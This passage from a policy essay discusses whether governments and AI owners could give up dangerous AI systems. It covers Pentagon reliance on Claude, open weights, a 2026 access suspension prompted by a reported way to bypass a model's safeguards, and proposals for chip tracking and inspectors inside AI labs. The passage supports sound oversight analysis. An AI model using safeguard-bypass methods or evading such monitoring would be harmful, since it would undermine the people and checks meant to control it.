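An owner has another reason to keep an AI system when people rely on it. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. Fortune (2026) quoted a Pentagon official who described "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" when they realised how dependent they might be on one supplier.

Many of the people who used Claude did not want to lose it. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some military staff were deliberately slow to replace it, and that the technology chief of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. The contractor Palantir had used Claude's coding tool to build parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild those parts. The head of another contractor said certifying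 a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

The Pentagon moved faster than that. By September it expected to have moved all its classified work off Claude within weeks, as Vincent reported. But it was replacing one AI model with another, which is much easier than doing without AI. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that swapping the models takes only minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. A government that gave up advanced AI altogether would have to find another way to do the work.

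Barnett expects dependence on AI to grow as it becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life. The people who would lose from a halt could see their losses immediately, while the catastrophe it prevented would remain hypothetical. He would reduce this problem by letting people keep using existing models, which is possible only if none of them is too dangerous to leave in use.

### Recognising the danger too late

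A would-be owner can give up an AI system without much difficulty before it exists, because there are no customers to disappoint and no copies to find. But there is also little evidence of what the system would do, so an optimist can easily dismiss the danger. Once the system exists, the owner may see convincing evidence of the danger, but by then the system is earning money, many people depend on it, and rivals have no good way to check whether the owner has deleted it.

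South Africa destroyed its nuclear bombs after they had lost most of their purpose. The owner of a dangerous AI might have to give it up when it was most useful, because the abilities that make it valuable, such as doing research or finding flaws in software, can also make it dangerous. Owners may be most tempted to keep AI that can automate AI research, because its danger, Barnett thinks, is less obvious than that of a system that could cause a disaster directly.

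Owners also may not notice when it becomes too late to turn back. Barnett says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development. METR, for example, could not say for certain whether Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Barnett concludes that governments should act before the evidence is clear. He wants them to prepare so that they could halt AI development later, but he isn't asking them to halt it now. Halting before the evidence is clear could be a serious mistake if the danger turned out to be small, because it would delay medical treatments and other benefits.

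### Open weights

A company that keeps a model's weights private can at least stop others from using it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which the company considered a minor problem. Anthropic kept the weights, and on 1 July it restored access to Fable with additional safeguards.

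Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are openly available. Its developer could delete its own copy, but everyone who had downloaded the model could still run it, change it and pass it on. A single government cannot withdraw it either, because copies will be in other countries.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that supports open weights and whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, acknowledges that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" but opposes banning them. It argues that open models increase competition, let customers avoid depending on one supplier, and help defenders against hackers who also have advanced AI. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, a failure in one would affect everyone.

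These are strong arguments for publishing models that are not very dangerous, but they are weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because one reckless user might be enough to cause one. In a reply to the letter, Anthropic doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population against it could take years.

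Anthropic also opposes banning open weights as a category. It argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. Anthropic would instead require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. Anthropic thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Anthropic would benefit commercially from limits on its open competitors, although its proposal would apply to its own models too.

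### Cheap steps that would keep restraint possible

Giving up AI is still practical while nobody has built a catastrophically dangerous model. A handful of companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Nvidia designs most AI chips. Barnett adds that few researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable AI, so a government might find it hard to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

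He recommends steps that would cost relatively little today:

- Governments would find out where chips are, crack down on smuggling and require new chips to report their location. They would encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Export controls would keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspections.
- Governments would pay for research into ways to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one.
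- Developers would have to report their models' abilities, their stocks of chips and any serious incidents. Inspectors might work permanently at their sites, as they do at American nuclear power plants.
- The United States and China would exchange information, such as the locations of their main data centres.

These steps would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down or require particular safety methods, because it too would need to know who was training which systems. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is might therefore all support the steps.

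The AI Frontiers essay on nuclear policy is more sceptical, arguing that the concentration of chip production is temporary because Chinese companies can eventually learn to do the same work and export controls give them more reason to try. Smugglers have also got advanced Nvidia chips into China. But China's own production is still far behind, so the concentration may last long enough to be useful. Barnett points out that new chipmaking methods have taken decades to mature.

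Some of the monitoring technology doesn't exist yet, but governments may not have to wait for it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would question employees, examine the hardware and read internal messages, code and records of experiments, but could not change anything. Companies would object to exposing their secrets to a rival, but the essay argues that states can already steal those secrets fairly easily.

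According to the essay, the main obstacle is a lack of political will. Political will was stronger in the summer of 2026 than before. The July letter in which AI company employees asked for a way to slow development had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of the month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither government has yet agreed to let the other's inspectors in.

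Inspectors inside the companies would probably notice a large new training run. They would find it much harder to prove that a company had deleted a model it trained before they arrived. This would not matter much if the existing models were safe enough to leave in use, because nobody would have to delete them.
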